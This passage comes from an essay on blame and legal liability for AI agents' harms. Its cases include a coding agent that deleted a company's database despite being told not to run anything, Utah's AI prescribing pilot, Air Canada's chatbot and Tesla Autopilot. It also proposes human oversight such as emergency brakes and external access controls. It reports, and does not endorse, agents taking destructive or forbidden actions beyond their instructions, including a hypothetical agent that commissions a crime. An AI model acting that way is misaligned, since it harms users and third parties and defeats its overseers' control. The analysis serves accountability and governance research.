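Cursor could have made its program ask for approval before sending commands to a hosting company. Crane points out that Cursor had acknowledged a serious bug in December 2025, after an agent kept working despite being told not to run anything. But destructive commands take many forms. The agent later quoted a rule from its instructions whose examples were dangerous commands for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, while this deletion was a web request.

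Anthropic could influence how often the model guesses when it should ask, but training could not have ruled out a wrong guess. Anthropic also could not have known about the token or that Railway had no delay.

PocketOS could have saved the data by keeping a backup elsewhere, Railway by delaying the deletion, or Cursor by requiring confirmation. Any one of these would have been enough, so each company scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. PocketOS gets the same score as Railway, even though it was a small customer that trusted a product Railway had named "backups".

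### Blame for the deletion

Matthias's argument fits the agent fairly well, since nobody could have predicted that it would respond to a mismatched credential by deleting a volume. But the parties only needed to know what the token permitted and how the interface would handle a deletion command, and both depended on ordinary software that did the same thing every time. Sparrow, who compares machines without a will of their own to landmines, would also look for the people who left the token accessible and the interface unguarded.

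Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could easily find people who neglected a precaution. The kind of harm was also foreseeable, because Crane lists earlier, public cases in which Cursor's agents had destroyed users' files. He uses these cases as evidence against Cursor, but they also weaken PocketOS's claim that it had no warning.

A pessimist's best reply is that these lapses were all modest. One person saved a token in a file, and another left an old interface unchanged. Together, the lapses may seem to carry enough blame for a ruined weekend. But if the data had belonged to a hospital and Railway had failed to recover it, the same lapses might have led to deaths, and there could then have been a responsibility gap on Da Silva's definition.

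Kiener's view implies that all these companies are answerable, since each contributed to the loss and had some duty to guard against it. Railway did much of what he asks for by publishing a post that explains what went wrong and what has changed. Tom's Hardware thought the post appeared to admit some culpability, but a company can give such an explanation without being at fault. PocketOS also owes its customers an answer, even if it thinks Railway is more to blame, because these rental firms chose PocketOS and many had probably never heard of Railway.

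List's account of firms also applies to Railway. Its engineers had protected website users who click the wrong button, but had kept immediate deletion for the automated scripts that relied on it. Each decision made sense on its own. The fault was overlooking that an AI agent can make the same mistakes as a person, but as fast as a script. That oversight is easier to attribute to the company than to any one engineer.

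When questioned after the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. An employee who wrote such a list would be accepting blame, but the agent's list does not reduce anyone else's blame. It is some evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions, but a model's after-the-fact answer to a question is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

### An emergency brake

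In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that firms treat AI models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, wrote that someone with the right authority must always be able to halt a model, even mid-task, and compared this to an emergency brake. He also argued that firms using a model remain responsible whatever assurances its provider gives. The argument from derivative responsibility supports his view, which is convenient for Microsoft as a seller of AI services, though Microsoft also uses models itself.

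Being able to stop an agent helps when harm builds up gradually. If an agent sends ten wrong invoices a minute, stopping it after five minutes limits the damage to 50 invoices, compared with 4,800 by the end of an eight-hour day. It would not have helped at PocketOS, even with someone watching and ready to act, because stopping the model would not have recalled a command that had already reached Railway.

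Delaying deletions works better than relying on someone to stop the agent as it acts. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow", and a 48-hour delay gives someone who was asleep when the mistake happened time to notice it. A bank can delay large payments in the same way. However, a firm cannot usefully delay the effects of a leak, because strangers may copy the data within seconds. The only reliable protections are to require approval before the agent releases data or to deny it access to the data.

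Besides the brake, Nadella wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them, and he wants every meaningful action to leave a record that people can read. These measures would have helped PocketOS more than the brake. But they limit only the actions that the firm does not need the agent to take. An agent that pays suppliers needs access to payments, and it may pay the wrong supplier before anybody can stop it.

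Stopping an agent can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving patients' records from an old system to a new one, and deletes each record from the old system before it has finished writing the new copy. If a manager stops it halfway, some records may be in neither system. She has the authority and the means to stop the agent, but to use them well she also needs to know what it is doing at that moment.

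### Utah withdraws the doctors

Approving every action beforehand avoids the problem of speed, but it is expensive, so firms want to relax it once an agent seems reliable. Utah is trying this with medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which software prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot and its doctors handle any medicine not applied to the skin.

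ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages of the pilot. Suppose the software prescribes a cream to a patient who has said she is allergic to it.

| Stage | Physicians' review | Who could have kept the cream from her |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Either physician, or the company |
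| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The company |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | The company |

In the first stage, the physicians are in much the same position as a doctor who countersigns a colleague's prescription. If they had time to read the patient's answers and missed the allergy, they are to blame for the mistake, but their approval doesn't excuse the original error. The company shares the blame if it gave them hundreds of cases an hour or hid the answers behind three menus.

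In the second stage, a physician's responsibility depends on when she reviews the case. If she reviews it on Friday, she cannot be responsible for the rash that appeared on Wednesday. But if she overlooks the allergy, she is responsible for letting the patient keep using the cream.

In the third stage, a physician will probably never see a given prescription unless something goes wrong. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 10 of them wrong, and a physician checks a random sample of 100. On average the sample contains one of the wrong prescriptions, and in about one month in three it contains none. The physician can be blamed for carelessness with the 100 she checks, but hardly for mistakes in the 900 she was not asked to look at. If anyone is to blame for those mistakes, it is whoever decided that a sample was enough.

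That decision depends on how good the evidence was. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The agreement figure may overstate the software's accuracy, because the physicians judge prescriptions it has already written, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. The absence of adverse events in the first stage shows only that the software and two physicians are safe together. The second stage tests the software without them, but software that seriously harmed 1 patient in 500 would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing that stage without such a case. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs.

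The company's responsibility therefore has to grow as the physicians' control shrinks, and its contract with the state reflects this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and its partners (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement also includes a disclaimer that the state does not endorse the technology. But the state must approve each stage in writing, so it has some control over whether patients lose their doctors' protection, and it remains responsible for that decision despite the disclaimer.

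The consumer group Public Citizen objected to pilots of this kind in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), citing medical researchers who warn that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The stages are not automatic, however. Another company, Doctronic, has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January under a similar plan. In November, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) found that a practitioner still authorised every request.

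Utah may soon adopt a stricter definition of review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft law published on 24 November would exclude from "meaningful review" sampling, checks made after the patient has received the result, review by a clinician who has too little time or information, and arrangements in which the software goes ahead unless someone objects. Nolla's later stages would not meet this definition. The state could still permit them under a temporary agreement, but they would not count as supervised by a doctor under the draft.

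### The employee named as accountable

Under the same draft, anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to constrain or disable a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a health care provider. The word "or" matters because many firms have people with one but not the other.

Suppose an insurer names a claims manager as the "accountable owner" of an agent that settles small claims, and she notices that it is refusing valid claims from a whole town. Only the IT department can cancel the agent's credentials, and it deals with requests within one working day. The agent handles 600 claims a day, so it may refuse dozens more people before IT acts. An engineer in the department could stop it in a minute but isn't allowed to without a request, so neither of them can stop the agent until her request reaches him.

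The manager may be to blame for anything she did badly herself, such as ignoring earlier complaints. Blaming her for the refusals that followed her request would be unfair, and would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. If she knew about the delay when she took the role, she should have objected, but a junior manager who expects to lose her job for objecting has a fairly good excuse. The senior managers who gave her the role without the power to stop the system herself have a much weaker excuse.

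*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes advisory review, in which someone can record a rejection while the agent carries on, from a gate that changes what the agent can do next. A firm can find out which it has by asking the accountable person to stop the agent on an ordinary afternoon and timing how long this takes. It should repeat the test at three in the morning, because an agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, and an employee who works 40 of them is on duty for less than a quarter of that time. Having Nadella's authorised person on duty at all hours would therefore require at least five such employees.

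Naming a person responsible for an AI agent can be useful even if she cannot stop it. Customers whose claims the agent refused need to know whom to ask, and she can find out what happened and tell them. That makes her answerable to customers, but the firm should not tell the public that she controls the agent.

### A model the firm cannot inspect

The insurer probably rents its model from a developer and cannot look inside it. This matters less than it seems because, as Nadella points out, nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. The developer's advantage is mostly that it has test results and knows about changes in advance. A model that behaved well in January may be replaced by March. Utah's draft would require hospitals to record which version of each tool they are running, and any firm could do the same.

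Like the judge with the unexplained risk score, the insurer has only a weak excuse, and it can choose limits that work regardless of what the model does. Crane stresses that PocketOS used the most expensive model available, with explicit safety rules. That is a fair reply to the charge that he cut corners, but a better model only makes a disaster less likely. If an agent makes a disastrous guess once in 100,000 tasks and performs 25,000 tasks a year, the chance of a disaster within the year is about 22%. A model that makes half as many such guesses reduces that chance to about 12%, while credentials that do not permit the disastrous action reduce it to zero.

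This reasoning doesn't apply when an agent can't do its task without the dangerous permission. An insurer's agent that answers letters from policyholders must be able to write to them, and it may send a cruel reply to a widow. If the developer and the insurer both tested it carefully for cruel replies, perhaps nobody is to blame. The insurer still owes her an apology, because the letter went out in its name.

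### When agents from different firms interact

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an agent to order medicines, and a wholesaler uses another to manage its stock. The chain's agent orders 20% more of a drug whenever the wholesaler warns of a shortage. The wholesaler's agent issues a warning whenever an order rises by more than 10%. Each rule is sensible, but when a busy week triggers a warning, the chain orders more, and the larger order triggers another warning. After eight rounds, the chain is ordering 4.3 times its usual amount, a small independent pharmacy has run out, and one of that pharmacy's patients is in hospital.

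Either firm could have broken the loop by pausing its own agent or capping its orders, so both had causal control, but neither knew the loop existed. The chain saw a series of warnings that seemed to confirm it was right to stock up, and the wholesaler saw rising demand. If each round took a week, somebody at the chain should have noticed the full warehouse well before the eighth, but if the agents traded every second, all eight rounds would take eight seconds, too little time for anyone to notice.

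The pessimists have a stronger case here than at PocketOS. Nobody handled a token carelessly, and the two firms only trade with each other, so they do not form an organisation that could be to blame in List's sense. Defenders can reply that people who connect automatic systems should expect feedback loops and set a cap. This reply is persuasive once a loop of this kind has happened before, but less so for the first one.

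On Kiener's view, both firms are still answerable to the patient, but each has only half of the records and can give her only half of an explanation. Nadella's proposal that firms share what went wrong after an incident would help her. His emergency brake would not, because each firm's authorised person saw an agent that seemed to be working properly.

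## Legal liability for an AI agent's decisions

The patient whose pharmacy ran out of medicine would want to know why it happened and who will pay for her hospital stay. A court has to settle the question of payment even if nobody deserves blame, because if it orders nobody to pay, she bears the cost herself. The law has several grounds for ordering someone to pay, and some depend much more than others on who had control.

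### Who pays for Ruth's injury

Suppose a heating company uses an AI agent to read customers' messages and schedule repairs. Ruth writes that she gets a headache whenever her boiler is on. An experienced dispatcher would suspect carbon monoxide and send an engineer at once, but the agent books a routine visit for the following week. Carbon monoxide poisoning puts Ruth in hospital, and her medical bills and lost earnings come to €60,000. The heating company bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another developer's model.

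Under the law of negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. If the heating company never tested the agent on messages about gas, Ruth has a good case. If it tested the agent thoroughly and its staff checked a sample of messages every day, it may owe her nothing. Negligence comes closest of all the routes to the philosophers' control and knowledge conditions, because a company is liable only for what it could and should have prevented. But people like Ruth would bear the loss whenever everyone had been careful. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

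Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that its defective products cause, even if the manufacturer was careful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains that Florida's courts use two tests for a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ruth could argue that anyone would expect software for boiler complaints to recognise the signs of carbon monoxide. Under the risk-utility test, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, such as sending a person every message that mentions an illness. This test raises the question of control again, because it depends on what the manufacturer could have done differently.

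Strict liability in its purest form requires neither carelessness nor a defect. It has traditionally applied to keepers of dangerous wild animals. If a statute imposed it on companies that use AI agents, Ruth would only have to prove that the agent's mistake caused her injury.

Employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. If a human dispatcher had carelessly misread Ruth's message, the heating company would have to pay even if it had chosen, trained and supervised him well.

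| Route | What Ruth must show | Who pays | If everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company was careless, and this caused her injury | The careless company | Ruth bears the loss |
| Product liability | The agent was defective | The software company | The software company still pays if the agent was defective |
| Strict liability | The agent's mistake caused her injury | Whoever the statute names | The same company still pays |
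| Employer's liability | A human dispatcher was careless at work | The heating company | Ruth bears the loss |

The heating company may have a contract that requires the software company to cover such losses. The contract could change who ends up paying, but it does not limit Ruth's rights. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which warns that contracts between businesses and their suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators".

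### Why software is not an employee

Employer's liability has the odd result that a company becomes harder to sue when it replaces an employee with software. If a careless dispatcher misreads Ruth's message, she can recover her €60,000 from his employer. If the company replaces him with software that makes the same mistake, she has to prove that the company itself was careless or that the software was defective. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who think that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

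Treating an AI agent as if it were an employee is an awkward way to assign liability for its decisions, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. An employer is liable only for what an employee does within the "scope of employment", and courts decide this partly by asking whether the employee was serving the employer's purposes or his own. For example, getting drunk during working hours can fall within a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. AI agents do not drink, get tired or run personal errands, so the usual signs that an employee has acted outside the scope of employment are missing.

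This problem seems manageable, because if an agent has no purposes of its own, a court could treat everything it does with the company's credentials as the company's business. Deciding whether an agent has done something wrong is harder, and it matters because an employer is liable only if the employee was at fault. Courts judge surgeons and brokers by the standards of their professions, but Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no profession. A court could compare Ruth's agent with a competent dispatcher, but it would have no such comparison for an agent doing a job no person has done.

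Agency law covers employment and other relationships in which one person, the agent, has authority to act on behalf of another, the principal. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents do not fit this law because it assumes one principal and one agent, while a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what the software does. The threat of liability also keeps human agents honest, but software has no money or reputation to lose. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same argument, also says that AI systems cannot make agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. It concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which should take full responsibility.

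Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, appears to take the opposite view. He writes that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such, because companies would otherwise have an incentive to replace staff with software that absolves them of mistakes. But he and his opponents both want a company to pay. They disagree about whether agency law is the right way to make it pay, and perhaps about which company should.

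Kolt uses agency law as a guide to what new rules might look like, but doesn't propose applying it directly to software. It would be dangerous to copy the principle that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Under that principle, the more independent the agent, the less likely the principal is to pay. Kolt quotes a warning that companies could then escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The commensurate-control principle has the same weakness, since it can also reward people for giving up control.

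Kolt therefore suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In Ruth's case, the heating company could have had a person read messages about illness, and the software company could have changed the agent's design. The model's developer may be far richer than either, but knew nothing about her boiler. Ability to pay is worth considering when deciding who should compensate Ruth, but it has no bearing on who is to blame.

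Kolt finds another principle of agency law more useful, under which principals are liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Applied to AI, it would cover a company that bought the cheapest agent without testing it. This liability normally extends only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits software this unpredictable.

Agency law can also make the supplier of an AI system liable. PYMNTS reports that a court let job applicants' discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. The supplier of a hiring system, and not just the employer, might therefore have to pay for discrimination. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

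### Customers who could have checked

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. But Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, as another page of its website stated. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused a partial refund.

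Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and took it to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". (Schneier attributes that phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.) Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

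Rivers found Air Canada negligent without evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline provided none. A wrong answer that the company could not explain was enough. When a company defends itself this poorly, negligence is not very different from strict liability. A company that brought test records to court might do better, so the decision is a limited guide for other companies. It was a small claim, and the employee who argued the airline's case did not produce the contract terms he or she relied on.

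In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. These summaries rewrite other people's words, whereas an ordinary search result directs the reader to them. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defences that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. It considered the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

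Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong ones every second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even 1% of it would be far more than people could review. If Google is liable for these mistakes, it is because Google decided to offer the service. Such liability would be a legal version of derivative responsibility.

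Both companies argued, in effect, that the customer should have caught the mistake. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Accepting the argument would have made customers responsible for overseeing a system they had no access to, without pay and without their agreement.

### Dividing a death into percentages

Tesla also blamed a user for not checking, and had more success because watching the road was plainly his job. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial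 over Autopilot Defects* describes it as the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Unlike a driver, she had not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

McGee settled with the victims before the trial, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom wrote before the trial that his careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

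Much of the evidence concerned Tesla's control over when and where drivers could use Autopilot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed an engineer to testify that Tesla could easily have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla intended its steering function for highways with a centre divider, but the road in this case had cross traffic, cyclists and no divider. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and at least two other manufacturers had already restricted their systems in this way. Tesla itself disabled the function if the driver's seatbelt was unfastened or the car exceeded 90 miles per hour.

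The engineer also testified about how Tesla dealt with inattentive drivers. When McGee ignored too many reminders, the car locked him out of Autopilot, but he could regain access by pulling over and resetting it, which took him two and a half minutes on average. The engineer thought that a week's suspension would have made McGee more careful, and Tesla has since introduced such a policy. The court ruled only that the jury could hear this evidence and decide whether it was convincing.

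In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). This split fits the commensurate-control principle fairly well. McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, while Tesla controlled where its software would run and how it responded to inattentive drivers.

Jurors can divide fault for a crash only among people and organisations, so the shares add up to 100% without the machine. The investigators in the earlier example, by contrast, assigned 30% of the control to the software and could hold nobody responsible for that share. The jury's method prevents a gap in liability, but there may still be a gap in blame, because the shares would add up to 100% even if two parties were each only slightly at fault.

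Most of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which do not depend on its percentage of the fault. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the award against it included $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm Hanson Bridgett explains that, in setting punitive damages, the jury had to consider how much Tesla knew about the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how much money it had, but could not award so much that it would destroy the company. The $200 million is 0.02% of Tesla's value, using the trillion-dollar estimate the firm mentions.

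Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In its brief supporting Tesla, the Chamber, a business federation, argues that the driver, McGee, was overriding the software by pressing the accelerator and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that manufacturers did not yet customarily restrict where drivers could use such software. That could be true even if two manufacturers did so, but it is a weak excuse for a company that was able to do the same.

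### New statutes in California and Europe

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who built, altered or used an AI system may not blame the harm on the system itself, according to PYMNTS. If Ruth sued in California, the heating company could not defend itself by saying "the agent decided".

Ruth could still lose. AB 316 prevents companies from treating a machine as the responsible party, but it does not create a duty to pay, so she would still have to show that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective. The law leaves open whether a careful company has to pay.

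The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further, making manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers software, as Giessler (2026) notes in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Cheong and colleagues add that the directive includes presumptions in favour of claimants, which help people like Ruth who cannot see how the software works.

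The directive also makes liability depend on what it calls the "manufacturer's control". Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually defend itself by showing that a product had no defect when it was first sold. That made sense for a kettle, which its maker doesn't alter after sale, but software companies keep changing their products. The new directive removes the defence if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update or the lack of one needed for safety. If Ruth's agent recognised gas leaks in January and an update in March made it worse at recognising them, the software company cannot defend itself by showing that the agent worked in January.

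Here, more control brings more liability, as the commensurate-control principle recommends. This might lead a manufacturer to give up the ability to update its product in order to limit how long it is liable, although customers would probably not want an AI agent that nobody could repair.

The directive compensates people for injuries and for damage to private property and data, so a company like PocketOS could not use it to recover the cost of losing its business records. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, and the heating company only used the agent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in October 2025, as Giessler notes. Ruth's claim against the heating company therefore depends on her own country's law of negligence. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, they could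 help a court decide what reasonable care involves for high-risk systems, but an agent that schedules boiler repairs may not count as one.

### Should a careful company pay?

Supporters of strict liability can point out that Ruth did nothing wrong and gained nothing from the money the heating company saved on dispatchers. If somebody has to bear the loss, it seems fairer that the company should, since it profits from the agent, can insure itself and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Strict liability would also spare Ruth the expense of proving what went wrong inside someone else's system.

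Strict liability can also encourage precautions that a court would never think to require. Suppose that having a person read every message about illness would cost the heating company €40,000 a year and prevent one injury like Ruth's each year. If no other company does this, a court may not consider its absence careless, so a company liable only for negligence has no financial reason to do it. A company that pays for every injury saves €20,000 a year by doing it. (If the precaution cost €80,000, the company would save money by letting people get hurt and paying them, so strict liability alone cannot guarantee safety.)

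Critics object that it is unfair for a company that tested everything to pay Ruth as much as one that tested nothing. The careful company should have fewer accidents and so pay less overall, but that doesn't help a small company whose only accident is very expensive. Insurance answers most of this objection if insurers will cover AI agents at a price small companies can afford. The unfairness is also easier to accept if paying does not imply guilt.

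The other objection is that liability will deter useful products. The Chamber argues that if manufacturers have to pay when reckless drivers misuse a safety feature, they will leave the feature out, and more people will die. This objection is much weaker for the heating company, which already has to pay for its dispatchers' careless mistakes. If the agent makes half as many mistakes as they do, the company will often save money by using it, even under strict liability.

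A carmaker is in a different position because it does not employ the people who drive its cars. In the earlier example, automated cars reduce road deaths from 40 a year to 20. The manufacturer of ordinary cars pays for almost none of the 40 deaths because drivers and their insurers are liable. If the manufacturer of automated cars had to pay €5 million for each of the remaining 20, it would owe €100 million a year even though its cars had halved the number of deaths. It would have to raise its prices, and some people would keep their ordinary cars.

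The higher prices may not deter buyers if their insurance becomes cheaper. If drivers' insurers had been paying €5 million for each of the 40 deaths, the insurers would save €200 million a year, twice the manufacturer's new cost. But many drivers carry far less insurance than that, so victims' families now bear much of the loss, and drivers have less to gain from switching. Strict liability for automated cars alone would then favour human-driven cars, which are more dangerous. This is a reason to compensate the victims of human drivers properly, or to phase in the manufacturer's liability, but not to leave the victims of automated cars with nothing.

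### What Ruth is still owed

If the heating company took every reasonable precaution and its insurer pays Ruth €60,000, she has been compensated. The payment fills the financial part of the responsibility gap without making anyone blameworthy.

Strict liability can make it harder for Ruth to get an explanation. To win a negligence case, she would have to find out what the company had tested, what it knew and who decided not to have a person read the messages. If the company must pay whether or not it was at fault, the court doesn't need to establish any of this. Insurers also like to settle early, which can end the case before anyone has explained what happened. On Kiener's view of strict moral answerability, the company would still owe her an answer after paying. Legislators could make that a legal duty by requiring companies to investigate such accidents and tell victims what they found.

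Punitive damages come closer to blame, because they express a judgement that the defendant behaved very badly. But the jury in Florida could award them only for conduct as serious as gross negligence, which Hanson Bridgett describes as showing "a conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's lives, safety or rights. So they are available only when somebody is clearly to blame, and then there is usually no responsibility gap.

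Criminal law has a similar limit, since serious crimes normally require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. The user did not ask for a crime, the people hired may not know they are committing one, and the agent has no mind in the legal sense. Krook proposes, among other things, strict criminal liability for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge.

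This would give prosecutors someone to charge, but it is much harder to justify than making the heating company pay Ruth. A criminal conviction accuses someone of wrongdoing, and that person must serve the sentence themselves, whereas a company can owe damages without being accused of anything, and its insurer can pay them.
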